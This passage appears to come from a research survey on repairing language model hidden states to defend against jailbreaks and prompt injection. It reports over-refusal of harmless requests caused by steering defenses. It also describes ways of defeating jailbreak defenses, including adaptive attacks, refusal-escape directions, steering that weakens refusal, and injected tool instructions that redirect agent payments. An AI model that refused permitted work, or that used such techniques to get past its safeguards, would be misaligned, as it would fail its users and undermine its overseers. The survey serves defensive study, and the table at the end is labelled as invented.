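| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.28% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.78% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.47% |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.09% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.21% |

CAST reduced the share of harmless neighbors answered by 26.3 points but lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points, so a designer who looked only at exam scores would miss this side effect. The damage varies by model. With AdaSteer, Mistral-7B answered 96.0% of the harmless neighbors, compared with 99.2% without steering. The type of damage also varies. With AlphaSteer, the harmless requests that Llama refused mostly had a familiar structure, and individual words seldom triggered a refusal.

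Standard tests of over-refusal can miss this damage too. Dang and colleagues also ran CAST and AdaSteer on Llama-3.1-8B and found that they refused 5.0% and 2.1% of harmless sensitive requests, no more than the undefended model. In Canesse and colleagues' tests, the same two methods refused 29.2% and 34.7% of the harmless neighbors. The settings may have differed, but a fixed set of sensitive questions is an easier test than harmless prompts built around a model's own failures. The 1.4% that Dang and colleagues report for TERM therefore does not show how it would treat such prompts.

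Repairs that aim for ordinary hidden states could cause a different problem by changing facts or instructions in the text. For example, a diffusion model that redraws part of every hidden state might do this while rarely causing refusals. The neighbor test would miss these changes because it counts any answer that is not a refusal as preserved, even if the answer is wrong. An evaluator would have to compare the content of answers with and without the repair to catch them.

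## Normal hidden states and safe hidden states

Applied to language models, the first two premises of image purification are that jailbreaks produce hidden states unlike those of ordinary text, and that moving these states back toward those of ordinary text makes the model behave acceptably. The second premise may fail even if the first holds, because an ordinary hidden state can also lead to a harmful answer.

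### Four kinds of hidden state

A hidden state $h$ is normal if ordinary text often produces states like it, so that its probability density $p(h)$ is high. It is safe if the model behaves acceptably when it continues from $h$. A state can have either property without the other:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | The model explains how to bake bread | The model fluently answers a plainly worded request for help with a scam |
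| **Not normal** | Heavy steering makes the model repeat a harmless phrase over and over | Steering suppresses refusal, and the model helps with a crime |

A repair that moves hidden states toward normal ones can fix both cases in the bottom row only if the nearest normal state is also safe. It is not designed to change the scam answer, because web text contains threats, frauds and instructions for crimes, and a model that learned to predict web text has normal states for writing them.

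Whether a hidden state is safe also depends on the rest of the conversation. A hidden state encodes some of its context, but later layers also use the states of earlier tokens. So the same vector could be safe after a question about bread and unsafe after a question about bombs.

Images are easier to repair because an attack does not change the correct label. The repair has worked if the purified picture still shows a cat and the classifier labels it "cat". A fluent request for help with a scam has no clean original to recover, because the harm is in what its writer meant. A repair that preserves that meaning leaves the request harmful.

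Some jailbreaks do have an original, because they disguise a request that the model would refuse if asked plainly. Removing the disguise would restore the plain request, but safety would still depend on the model's training to refuse it. In all other cases, the repair has to change what the request means or make the model refuse.

Designers who aim for refusal are choosing how the model should respond rather than restoring anything, and image purification involves no such choice. AST, the unconditional steering method that Canesse and colleagues tested, learns its direction from harmless prompts, each paired with a refusing reply and a complying one. Because both replies share the same prompt, the difference between them mostly captures refusal, not harm. AST then adds this direction in the middle half of the model's layers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) points out that deciding when to intervene does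 not settle what the model should write instead. It combines steering toward refusal with steering toward a constructive alternative.

### The persona experiment

Luo and colleagues designed an experiment to improve steering, but it also distinguishes normal hidden states from safe ones. They steered the chat version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama toward being evil, sycophantic or prone to making up facts, using steering vectors for character traits, called persona vectors. They then used the Generative Latent Prior, their diffusion model of hidden states, to move the steered states back toward the natural region.

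For each trait, the model answered 20 questions ten times, and the team varied the steering strength from 0.2 to 5. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for fluency. At the same fluency, the repaired answers showed all three traits more strongly. For example, when asked about privacy, the unrepaired "evil" model wrote a muddled boast about its supreme knowledge, while the repaired one wrote about listening to "screams of despair" and exploiting people's wishes.

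The repair made the states more normal without making them safe. A simple mixture explains how this can happen. Suppose a share $\pi_g$ of ordinary hidden states comes from acceptable text, with density $p_g$, and the remaining share $\pi_b$ comes from harmful text, with density $p_b$. The score of the whole mixture is then

$$\nabla \log p(h) = \Pr(g \mid h)\,\nabla \log p_g(h) + \Pr(b \mid h)\,\nabla \log p_b(h)$$

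Here $\Pr(b \mid h)$ is the probability that a state at $h$ came from harmful text. If steering has already made that probability high, the second term dominates, and following the score leads to more typical harmful text. The Generative Latent Prior was trained on general web pages, where villains and cruel opinions are common enough that hidden states from such text fall within the natural region.

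The two privacy answers had the same fluency score, 34, but the team used a steering strength of 2 without the repair and 3 with it, so the experiment does not show that the repair strengthens a persona at a fixed strength. At equal strength, the repair might weaken the trait somewhat while improving fluency more. Luo and colleagues chose a moderate amount of noise to keep the steered concept. More noise would remove more of both the persona and the question.

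The experiment also doesn't settle what would happen with a model trained only on benign states, as MANATEE's is. The formula above has no second term for such a model, so its score always points toward more typical benign states. That could weaken an evil persona, but a shift along a direction in which benign states vary widely would mostly survive, as in the earlier Gaussian example. The outcome also depends on what counts as benign. Cruelty can stay inside the benign region if the training text includes novels with convincing villains, but leaving those novels out may make the repair damage responses to harmless requests for fiction.

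A direct test would be to train one diffusion model on general text and another on benign text only, then use both to repair the same steered states at the same strength. The test should measure how much of the persona remains and whether the answers still address the questions, because a repair that erased everything would get a perfect score if only the persona were measured.

### Moving toward benign states can make a model less safe

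Even a prior trained only on benign states could cause harm if it made the later layers process a dangerous request as harmless. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering with no harmful purpose made jailbreaks more likely to succeed. The steering moved the hidden states of harmful requests toward those typical of harmless requests. It also made the first few tokens of the answer less likely to begin a refusal and more likely to begin a compliant reply.

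A hidden state can represent both what a request is about and whether the model should refuse it. A repair that changes the subject from bombs to bread makes the answer harmless, but if the repair removes only the refusal signal, the model may explain how to make the bomb. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering vectors partly overlap with the direction that controls refusal, which helps explain why steering for another purpose can change how often attacks succeed.

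Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, describe the gap between recognizing harm and refusing it mathematically. Let $a(x)$ measure how strongly the model tends to answer rather than refuse an input $x$, written as a list of embedding values. Let $U(x)$ contain the directions along which a small change to $x$ alters the model's reading of the request as harmful. They take the gradient of $a$ and remove the part that lies in $U(x)$:

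$$r(x) = \nabla a(x) - P_{U(x)}\nabla a(x)$$

where $P_{U(x)}$ projects onto $U(x)$. If $r(x)$ is not zero, a small step along it makes an answer more likely while leaving the model's reading of the harm unchanged, to a first approximation. Chen and colleagues call these refusal-escape directions.

The paper also shows why the directions are hard to eliminate. Parts of the architecture, such as normalization and the residual connections, generally contribute to $r(x)$. The attention layers and MLPs would have to cancel these contributions while still supporting good answers to benign requests, which creates a trade-off between safety and usefulness under the paper's assumptions. The theory covers small continuous changes to embeddings, whereas a user can only swap whole tokens. But an activation repair makes continuous changes, so it could accidentally move a state along a similar direction,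 and measuring the distance to the benign region would not reveal the mistake.

### Are jailbreak states anomalous?

Researchers often support the first premise by showing that jailbreak and benign prompts have separable hidden states, meaning that some boundary divides the two groups. This does not show that jailbreak states are anomalous, meaning improbable under a model of benign states. English and French sentences, for example, are easy to separate, but neither is anomalous in a bilingual collection. A classifier trained on both groups only needs the states to be separable, but a repair that learns from benign states alone needs jailbreak states to be anomalous.

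There is good evidence that jailbreak and benign prompts produce separable hidden states. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compared hidden states across several model families. In Mamba, a type of model that does not use ordinary attention, the difference between the two kinds of prompts appeared in early layers and grew with depth.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, provide better evidence of anomaly, because their detector, MTK, learns from benign examples what a normal prompt looks like. It works as follows:

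1. Store the hidden states of 800 benign and 800 openly harmful prompts at every layer.
2. At each layer, sort the stored prompts by their distance from the new prompt and record how far down the list its nearest benign neighbors are, averaging over ten of them.
3. Compare the resulting list of ranks, one per layer, with the lists that benign prompts produce, and flag the prompt if its list is unusual.

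On Llama-2-7B, MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary benign prompts. But it detects unusual paths through the layers. In one example, jailbreak prompts most resembled harmful requests in the middle layers, then moved closer to benign prompts in the later ones. A repair based only on a late layer could miss the problem, because the state there has already moved toward the benign region.

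The position in the text matters too. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted one region to 8,000 benign instructions and another to 10,000 malicious ones. Jailbreak states often overlapped the benign region at the end of the prompt, then moved toward the malicious region as the model wrote its answer. On Vicuna-7B this happened almost immediately, but Llama-2-7B wrote more than 37 tokens first. These results are compatible with MTK's because MTK follows the prompt's last token through the layers, while TrajGuard follows the answer token by token.

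TrajGuard stopped an average of 95% of attacks across 12 kinds of jailbreak, with false alarms on fewer than 1.5% of benign inputs. It relies on both hidden states and the generated text. When the risk score stays high for three steps in a row, generation pauses and a language model judges whether the text so far is harmful. Liu and colleagues added this check because hidden states near the malicious region can accompany harmless text. States in that region are not necessarily anomalous either, because plainly worded malicious requests also produce them.

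Other experiments suggest that some apparent separation comes from the wording of the test data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that read hidden states, to tell malicious prompts from benign ones. Accuracy exceeded 98% on new prompts from the same datasets but fell sharply on malicious prompts from other datasets. One probe for Llama-3.1-8B detected only 7.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and a probe for the 70-billion-parameter version detected 0.5%.

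Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B had classified 99.5% of the original prompts in one dataset correctly, but it classified only 20.6% of the innocent versions as benign. When the team also rephrased the innocent versions, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The probe had mostly learned the phrasing of the dataset's prompts. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets.

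The collapse partly reflects training on a single malicious dataset. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested probes across 13 benchmarks, each time training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out. They measured AUC, the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't drop merely because the best threshold differs between datasets. In one transfer test, probes reached an AUC of 0.93 on Llama and 0.96 on Qwen, but only 0.74 on Gemma.

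Appending an instruction to classify the request raised the Gemma figure to 0.93. Across the benchmarks, the probes ranked prompts about as well when the instruction named meaningless classes "A" and "B" as when it named malicious and benign classes. David and Fomin therefore do not claim that their probes measure harmfulness itself. Their results show that a useful signal can transfer to new datasets even if it doesn't directly measure harm.

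Anomaly detection has also had mixed results outside jailbreaks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found detectors that worked well on some tasks, but none that did so across all models and tasks. The first premise therefore holds for some jailbreaks, at some layers and some points in the answer. That can be enough for a useful alarm, but a repair at one fixed layer works only if the state there is abnormal whenever it is dangerous.

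### States that no prompt can produce

A mathematical result seems to give the first premise a firmer basis. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely produces hidden states that no prompt can produce. (A function is surjective if it reaches every point in its target space.) Prompts are made of discrete tokens, so there are only countably many of them, even with no limit on length. The states they produce are isolated points in a continuum of possible vectors.

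Write the steered state at position $i$ as

$$\tilde r_i = F(\tilde r_{<i}, s_i) + \lambda v$$

where $F$ is the model's ordinary computation, $s_i$ is the current token, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is its strength. Let $r'_k$ be the unsteered state at some position of another prompt. The squared distance between them,

$$g = \|r'_k - \tilde r_i\|^2$$

is zero only if the states match exactly. For models with smooth activation functions, $g$ is a real-analytic function of the model's weights and the steering vector, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Mishra and colleagues show that $g$ is not zero everywhere, so weights drawn at random have probability zero of producing a match. Earlier work had shown that training preserves the property this argument relies on.

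They prove the same result for steering vectors computed the usual way, as a difference of averages. Someone could choose a vector to force a match at one position, but the states would then almost surely differ at the next.

Experiments on three models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer agreed with the theorem. An algorithm that tries every token in turn recovered prompts from their ordinary hidden states, but it couldn't match even the first token when given steered states. The tokens whose states came closest usually spelled out the original prompt, and running the model on them produced unsteered behavior. Prompts that overcame refusal by including many examples moved the hidden states farther from the steered ones, even though the model's behavior became more similar to steered behavior.

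The theorem rules out only exact matches between steered states and states that prompts can produce. A steered state a billionth of a unit from an ordinary one would still satisfy it, so the theorem does not show that a defense can detect abnormal states by checking whether a prompt could have produced them. Counting prompts cannot rule out near matches either, because with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about as many 800-token prompts as points on a grid with ten positions along each of 4,096 coordinates. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work, though the distances they measured in their experiments suggest that strong steering is detectable in practice.

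The theorem helps even less with jailbreaks, because every hidden state in a jailbreak comes from a prompt and is therefore reachable by definition. The theorem applies to someone who can edit hidden states directly, as the defender does.

A repaired state may therefore also be one that no prompt can produce. The theorem covers fixed steering vectors, but a similar argument applies to a repair that adds continuous random noise. Unless the denoising maps many noise draws to the same point, the probability that the repaired state exactly matches one a prompt can produce is zero. The later layers would then receive a vector they had never processed in training.

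That alone is not a serious objection, since a new prompt also produces new vectors and models usually handle them well. The repaired state's distance from familiar states matters more. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models a loss of capability that grows as steering pushes states away from the natural region. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), which used simple questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, steering along a surface fitted to ordinary states produced more natural outputs than steering in a straight line. Neither finding concerns safety, but both suggest that a careful repair can keep the later layers working.

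A greater risk is that the Generative Latent Prior, which processes each token separately, could return an ordinary vector that conflicts with the tokens before it. If a repair makes one token's state resemble a question about bread while its neighbors still represent a question about bombs, the later layers receive a combination that may be rare in training, even though each vector is common.

### The cost to unusual but legitimate requests

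A defense that repairs abnormal states will also alter benign requests that look abnormal. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is a jailbreak, and a detector catches 95% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 5% of benign prompts. Out of a million prompts, it would flag 950 jailbreaks and 49,950 benign requests, so about 98% of the repairs would change benign prompts.

False alarms also affect some users more than others. Zhang and colleagues set several detectors to flag about 5% of ordinary benign prompts, then tested them on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods.

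| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSF, a classifier of last-layer states | 38% | 5% | 32% |
| HiddenDetect, similarity to a refusal direction | 83% | 5% | 6% |
| SaP, a fitted safe region | 73% | 4% | 3% |
| SelfDefend, a separate language model | 99% | 4% | 55% |
| MTK | 95% | 5% | 2% |

Zhang and colleagues say that most detectors raised many more false alarms on these prompts, but only four of the seven they compared with MTK did. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Of the detectors in the table, only SelfDefend had a false alarm rate that high. Adding harmless examples of this kind to HSF's training data lowered its false alarm rate on them from 32% to 27%, but also lowered the share of jailbreaks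 it caught from 38% to 23%. MTK also needs such examples, which make up a quarter of its benign reference prompts.

Sometimes the extra examples work very well. The detector in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) initially fired on 78% of harmless requests placed inside a jailbreak template. After training on difficult harmless examples, it fired on none of them. But designers can only add the kinds of harmless requests they think of.

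In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), steering toward refusal raised the refusal rate on two sets of harmless but sensitive prompts by 10 to 18 percentage points, with little or no loss on general knowledge and mathematics tests.

Rare topics are the hardest case because a model of normal states is trained on few examples of them. A toxicologist's question about an obscure poison or a historian's question about a wartime weapon may be legitimate, unusual and close in wording to a dangerous request. The overall false alarm rate can obscure this problem. If a topic makes up 0.1% of traffic, a detector could flag every question about it and raise the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

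Even a perfect denoiser would favor common topics. Suppose the typical states for a common topic and a rare one lie a distance $D$ apart, and the common topic is 1,000 times as frequent. The repair adds Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ to a state from the rare topic. On average, the log odds that the noisy state came from the rare topic are

$$\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2} - \ln 1000$$

These odds favor the rare topic only if $D$ is greater than about $3.7\sigma$. If both topics were equally common, the odds would favor the correct one at any distance. With enough noise, the statistically best reconstruction of a question about a rare drug may be a question about a common one, and the model could then give a fluent, polite answer about the wrong drug.

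## Testing activation repair against an informed attacker

A repair can move hidden states to a safe region for every known jailbreak and still fail against an attacker who knows how it works. The third premise of the argument for purification is that such an attacker cannot succeed. When researchers tested this premise on image purifiers, the purifiers lost much of their reported robustness. For activation repair, what the premise means depends on what the attacker can see and change.

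### Three kinds of attacker

Athalye and colleagues advise defenders to list exactly what an attacker knows, because papers use labels such as "white-box" differently. They argue that a test is convincing only if the attacker knows at least the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the model.

A user who can only send prompts sees the model's replies and, on some services, its probabilities for each token. This user cannot read or edit hidden states but can rephrase a request and try again. Against such users, a defender can claim that at most a certain share of harmful requests succeed within a certain number of tries. The share is hard to interpret without the number of tries.

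Other attackers can study an open copy of the model and the repair. Designers have tested many repairs on Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, whose weights anyone can download. An attacker can run one of these models locally with the repair, compute gradients through both, and send only the finished prompt to the real system. Keeping the repair secret may not help much. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, rebuilt a steering defense's vector from its published recipe. Its cosine similarity to the deployed vector was at least 0.97 with the same training samples and about 0.9 with different ones. A useful robustness claim is therefore that few attacks succeed even when the attacker knows everything except the random draws on the real system.

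Someone who runs the weights can leave the repair out, so it makes no sense to claim that a removable repair is robust against them. Image researchers seldom had to consider such an attacker. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that anyone who can fine-tune an image classifier can trivially make it inaccurate. A language model's owner, however, may want the harmful answer. A fix in the weights, like ASGuard's, is harder to remove, but the owner can still fine-tune the model again.

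The third case matters less for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. The attack targets the person running the model, who therefore has good reason to keep the repair.

### Language model defenses under adaptive attack

The best evidence on informed attackers comes mostly from defenses other than activation repair. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Attack success rates were near zero in most of the original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

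| Defense | What it does | Success of an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark trusted text or repeat the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | 98% |
| MetaSecAlign | Fine-tunes the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| PromptGuard, Protect AI, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
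| MELON | Runs the model twice to reveal injected instructions | 95% |

These figures come from different benchmarks, so they cannot be used to rank the defenses. But they show that a fixed set of attack prompts can greatly understate a defense's vulnerability. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Against MELON, a search that used no knowledge of the defense succeeded 76% of the time, and knowing the defense added 19 percentage points.

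Hidden-state defenses can fail in the same way. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found that one such defense, with a reported attack success rate of 0%, did not hold against an informed attacker, although the paper's best attack on a rebuilt defense succeeded only 7% of the time.

CounterSteer is a more encouraging case. It defends agents against prompt injection by changing the hidden state of every token in text that a tool returns, such as an email or a web page. At three layers it subtracts a fixed vector and restores the original length:

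$$\tilde h = \|h\|\,\frac{h - \alpha\sigma \hat d}{\|h - \alpha\sigma \hat d\|}$$

The direction $\hat d$ comes from comparing cases in which the model followed an injected instruction with cases in which it did not. $\sigma$ is the typical spread of hidden states along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The aim is to make the model treat the text as information to read, without obeying it. These are some of the results for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI:

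| Test | Attacks that succeed without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed AgentDojo attacks | 47.5% | 7.9% |
| Attacks rewritten over six rounds against the defended agent | 67.3% | 17.5% |
| Attacks from an earlier human competition | 128 of 2,052 | 0 of 2,052 |
| Gradient attack that knows the exact vector and strength | 22 of 52 | 2 of 52 |

In the fixed AgentDojo test, every attack that still succeeded involved a user who had told the agent to follow instructions in the document. A repair that uses only the document has no information about whether the user gave that permission.

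The adaptive attacks in this test may have been weaker than those of Nasr and colleagues. In Russinovich's test, PIGuard kept attack success near zero in two groups of AgentDojo tasks, but Nasr and colleagues reached 71% against the same filter. The models and search methods differed, so the comparison is only a hint. Russinovich also lists attacks that nobody has yet tried on CounterSteer, including longer searches. The result is good evidence that an activation defense can keep much of its effect against an informed attacker, but 17.5% is a lower bound on how often a better attacker would succeed.

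Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack than their predecessors, but they distinguish preventing typical attacks from withstanding the worst one. They think the field has barely improved at withstanding the worst attack.

### How attacks on text differ from attacks on images

Text is discrete, so an attacker has to replace whole tokens. This gives the defender some help, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and is a poor guide to what happens when a word is swapped. It also makes testing harder, since an automated attack may fail even when a successful prompt exists. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{102}$ possible 20-token sequences. On a selected set of defenses and tasks, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

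Defending a language model is harder because the attacker isn't limited to small changes to the input. Rando and colleagues trace this difference from image attacks to the attacker's goal, which is to get a harmful answer. Such an answer is unacceptable whatever prompt produced it, so the prompt need not stay close to any original.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) illustrates what can go wrong when a test limits changes to text the way image attacks limit changes to pixels. One of its attacks could change the embeddings of an entire prompt by a Euclidean length of at most 0.5. Over 100 steps, the attack lowered the detector's average score on 20 jailbreak prompts from 3.681 to 3.675, less than 0.2% of the drop needed to reach the threshold of 0, and no prompt came near it. This may be because the detector is strong or because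 the limit is tiny, and a user who types a different word isn't bound by that limit. The paper also tests attacks without the limit, which are more relevant to real users.

Whether an attack succeeded is a matter of judgment, which mainly makes testing harder. Rando and colleagues note that automated judges often count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A judge can also make a defense look more effective than it is if both miss the same harmful replies. Activation repair makes judging harder still because it can produce garbled text, which may be neither harmful nor useful. Agent tasks are easier to score because a program can check, for example, whether the agent sent the attacker's email.

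Rando and colleagues argue that a person can split a harmful request into questions that each seem harmless. They are replying to the argument that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than image errors, because a chat model should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier must still label a picture of guacamole correctly.

Finally, one reply involves many tokens and layers. This gives the defender many places to notice and correct a problem, but a repair at one layer or position may miss it. Russinovich looked for the point at which a model decides to use an attacker's value in an otherwise legitimate tool call, such as a payment to the wrong account. Simple probes could not predict the decision from the injected text or the end of the prompt, with AUC values between 0.45 and 0.53. They reached 0.82 to 0.90 when the model wrote the value, which in the compromised cases was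 typically about 1,300 characters into the output. A tester therefore has to check the whole reply, because a repaired prompt may still lead to a harmful action.

Many of these differences shrink when a model also accepts images. The attacker then has a continuous input again, and a limit on pixel changes may make sense. A text-only evaluation of such a model leaves out the attacks that image researchers know best how to run.

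### Which lessons from images carry over

The ratings below are inferences from the image experiments and the tests of language model defenses. Nobody has tested all five lessons on activation repair.

| Lesson from images | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Compute gradients through the whole defense | In part |
| Test with the random draws fixed and known | Yes, for repairs that use randomness |
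| Count repeated tries | Yes |
| Take a vote over several runs | In part |
| Certify a radius around the input | Not for ordinary prompts |

A tester who uses a gradient attack still needs exact gradients. A diffusion repair might run about 20 steps for each token, so a faulty gradient approximation could make the repair look robust, as happened with DiffPure. Kassis and colleagues say that neither their theorem nor their gradient method depends on images, and they expect the same weakness in purifiers for speech and video. But speech and video are continuous signals, while text is made of discrete tokens, so even with a perfect gradient the tester must still find real tokens that have the desired effect.

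This changes what one of the 2018 warning signs means. A black-box attack that beats a white-box attack suggests a problem with the gradients when the inputs are images, but with text it may only mean that gradients don't help much in choosing words. In Russinovich's tests on altered tool arguments, gradient attacks did no better than ordinary injected text, while a simple search over wordings broke the defense on most examples. Russinovich attributes the poor gradient results to weakness in those attacks and does not treat them as evidence of robustness.

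Testing also takes more computation when a repair is slow. Nasr and colleagues cite a standard gradient attack that evaluates 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 candidates in total, to find one short addition to a prompt. If a diffusion repair takes eight times as much computation as the language model, each evaluation takes nine times as much as it would without the repair. A defender may therefore be tempted to test with fewer steps than a real attacker could run.

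The lesson about random draws applies to repairs that add noise, such as the Generative Latent Prior. The tester should run the attack first without and then with the attacker knowing the draws, and compare the results. Language models also choose tokens at random in normal use, so the tester has to control that separately. Turning off random token choice may not be enough. Russinovich always picked the most probable token, yet the undefended attack success rate still varied from 43.2% to 48.9% between runs. Small numerical differences can change one token and then everything after it.

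Repeated tries matter at least as much for text, because a user can see from the reply that an attack failed and try another wording. Russinovich tested 24 wordings on each of 18 examples for two kinds of attack. One is meant to make the agent call a tool of the attacker's choice, and the other to change a value in a legitimate call.

| Attack on CounterSteer | Success per attempt | Expected after 24 tries if all examples were equally vulnerable | Examples actually broken |
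|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's choice of tool | 0.7% | 16% | 3 of 18 (17%) |
| Altered value | 30.3% | Over 99.9% | 13 of 18 (72%) |

The expected figures use the formula $1-(1-q)^{24}$ from the discussion of repeated purification. For altered values, five examples resisted every wording, so vulnerability varied between examples, as it did between images with DiffPure. Without the defense, 70.8% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded on each of the 18 examples. CounterSteer therefore more than halved the success rate of individual attempts, but an attacker who tried every wording still succeeded on 13 of the 18 examples.

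Voting transfers directly to text classifiers, which have a fixed set of labels. Chat replies rarely match word for word, so a defender would have to take the vote on something simpler, such as whether to refuse or which tool to call. Each vote also requires generating several full replies. As with images, voting helps the attacker when an attack succeeds on most runs.

Certified radii are the least useful lesson for ordinary prompts. A defender could prove that every hidden state within a distance $R$ of a given state leads to the same decision to refuse. But the proof covers only prompts whose hidden states stay within $R$, and a user who can rewrite the whole request doesn't have to stay within that distance. Rando and colleagues see little hope for principled defenses while the attack space has no clear bounds. A guarantee could make sense for a narrower problem, such as an attacker who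 can add at most a fixed number of tokens to a known request. Rando and colleagues mention such problems as a possible way to make progress measurable, although solving them would not show that a model is safe from jailbreaks in general.

### The trigger is part of the target

Many repairs switch on only when a score $c(h)$ crosses a threshold $\tau$. The score usually comes from a learned component, so an attacker can look for inputs that it scores wrongly. The switch also creates a shattered gradient, as rounding does in an image purifier. Its output is constant except for a jump at $\tau$, so a standard gradient attack may fail for that reason alone.

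Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, tested a repair with such a trigger. Their method, JRS-Rem, protects models that read both images and text. It measures how much adding an image changes the hidden state, $\Delta h$, and how far that change points along a direction $d$ associated with jailbreaks:

$$s = \Delta h \cdot d, \qquad \tilde h = h - s\,d \quad \text{if } \frac{s}{\|\Delta h\|} > \tau$$

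With $\tau = 0.2$, the method reduced the attack success rate on one model from 84.9% to 12.4% on HADES, a set of harmful requests paired with images. Removing an equally large component along a random direction left the rate at 84.2%, which is good evidence that the chosen direction matters.

Wei and colleagues then gave an attacker full knowledge of the model, the directions, the threshold and the repair rule, and used a smooth approximation of the threshold to compute gradients. On 100 examples, the attack's success rate rose only from 12% to at most 14%. This is the right kind of test, and the result supports the method. But they tested only one model, and the attack had to use the same image patch for every example, so an attack tailored to each image might do better.

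Their threshold experiments also suggest that setting $\tau = 0$ would avoid the jump. At $\tau = 0.2$, the hidden state jumps by 20% of the length of $\Delta h$ when the repair turns on. At $\tau = 0$, the repair turns on where $s$ is zero, so it starts with no change and grows smoothly. On the same model, lowering the threshold to zero further reduced attack success on HADES, from 12.4% to 11.4%, but accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 64.0% to 59.3%. A defender could accept the lower accuracy to get a repair that is easier to test. Wei and colleagues do not propose this, and they ran the informed attack only with the jump in place.

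CounterSteer avoids the switch by changing every token that a tool returns. This gives an attacker one less thing to fool, but the fixed strength of the change still determines which attacks CounterSteer can overcome. It also alters harmless documents. On AgentDojo, gpt-oss-20b kept 94.4% of its usual performance on harmless tasks. But when Russinovich placed questions inside the altered text, accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell by 10.8 points.

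### A test protocol with invented figures

Suppose a defender has built a diffusion repair with a trigger for a chat model with 8 billion parameters. The repair and all its figures are invented. Before the final test, the defender writes down a claim that the test could refute:

*An attacker who knows the model, the repair and the threshold, but not the random draws, gets harmful answers to at most 10% of 200 test requests, with 20 submissions per request. The model still answers at least 90% of similar harmless requests correctly.*

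The defender then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the layer, threshold and noise level on development data, and keep the test requests for one final run. Leave out whole types of jailbreak during development, since an attacker may use a new type. Russinovich had an alternative design that won every development comparison but did worse on the test data.
2. Run the model without the repair, with the repair, and with random changes of the same size. The random changes show how much of the effect comes from general disturbance.
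3. Attack the complete system, including the trigger, with gradients and with methods that search over text directly. Run the attack with the draws unknown and then known.
4. Ask people to break the defense after explaining how it works.
5. Check the replies by hand and count garbled answers separately from refusals. For harmless requests, check that the answers are correct.

The first run of the informed attack succeeds on 2% of requests, while ordinary published jailbreaks succeed on 3%. The informed attacker could reuse those jailbreaks, so the 2% figure must understate the attacker's best success rate. The defender finds that the trigger has been blocking the gradients, replaces it with a smooth approximation when calculating them, and runs the attack again.

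| Invented result | No repair | Random change | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreaks, one submission | 62% | 55% | 3% |
| Published jailbreaks, 20 submissions | 85% | 80% | 12% |
| Informed attack, draws unknown | 92% | 88% | 46% |
| Informed attack, draws known | 92% | – | 58% |
| Human testers who know the defense | 94% | 90% | 51% |
| Broken by any attack with draws unknown | 97% | 95% | 63% |
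| Harmless requests answered correctly | 95% | 86% | 83% |

The repair fails both parts of the claim. An honest summary would lead with 63%, the share of requests that at least one realistic attack broke, rather than the 3% broken in a single try with known jailbreaks. With 200 requests, the standard error of the 63% figure is about three points, so sampling error does not explain the failure. The 63% excludes the attack with known random draws, because a real attacker would not know them. That attack shows that about 12 points of the protection against the informed attack depended on the attacker not knowing the draws.

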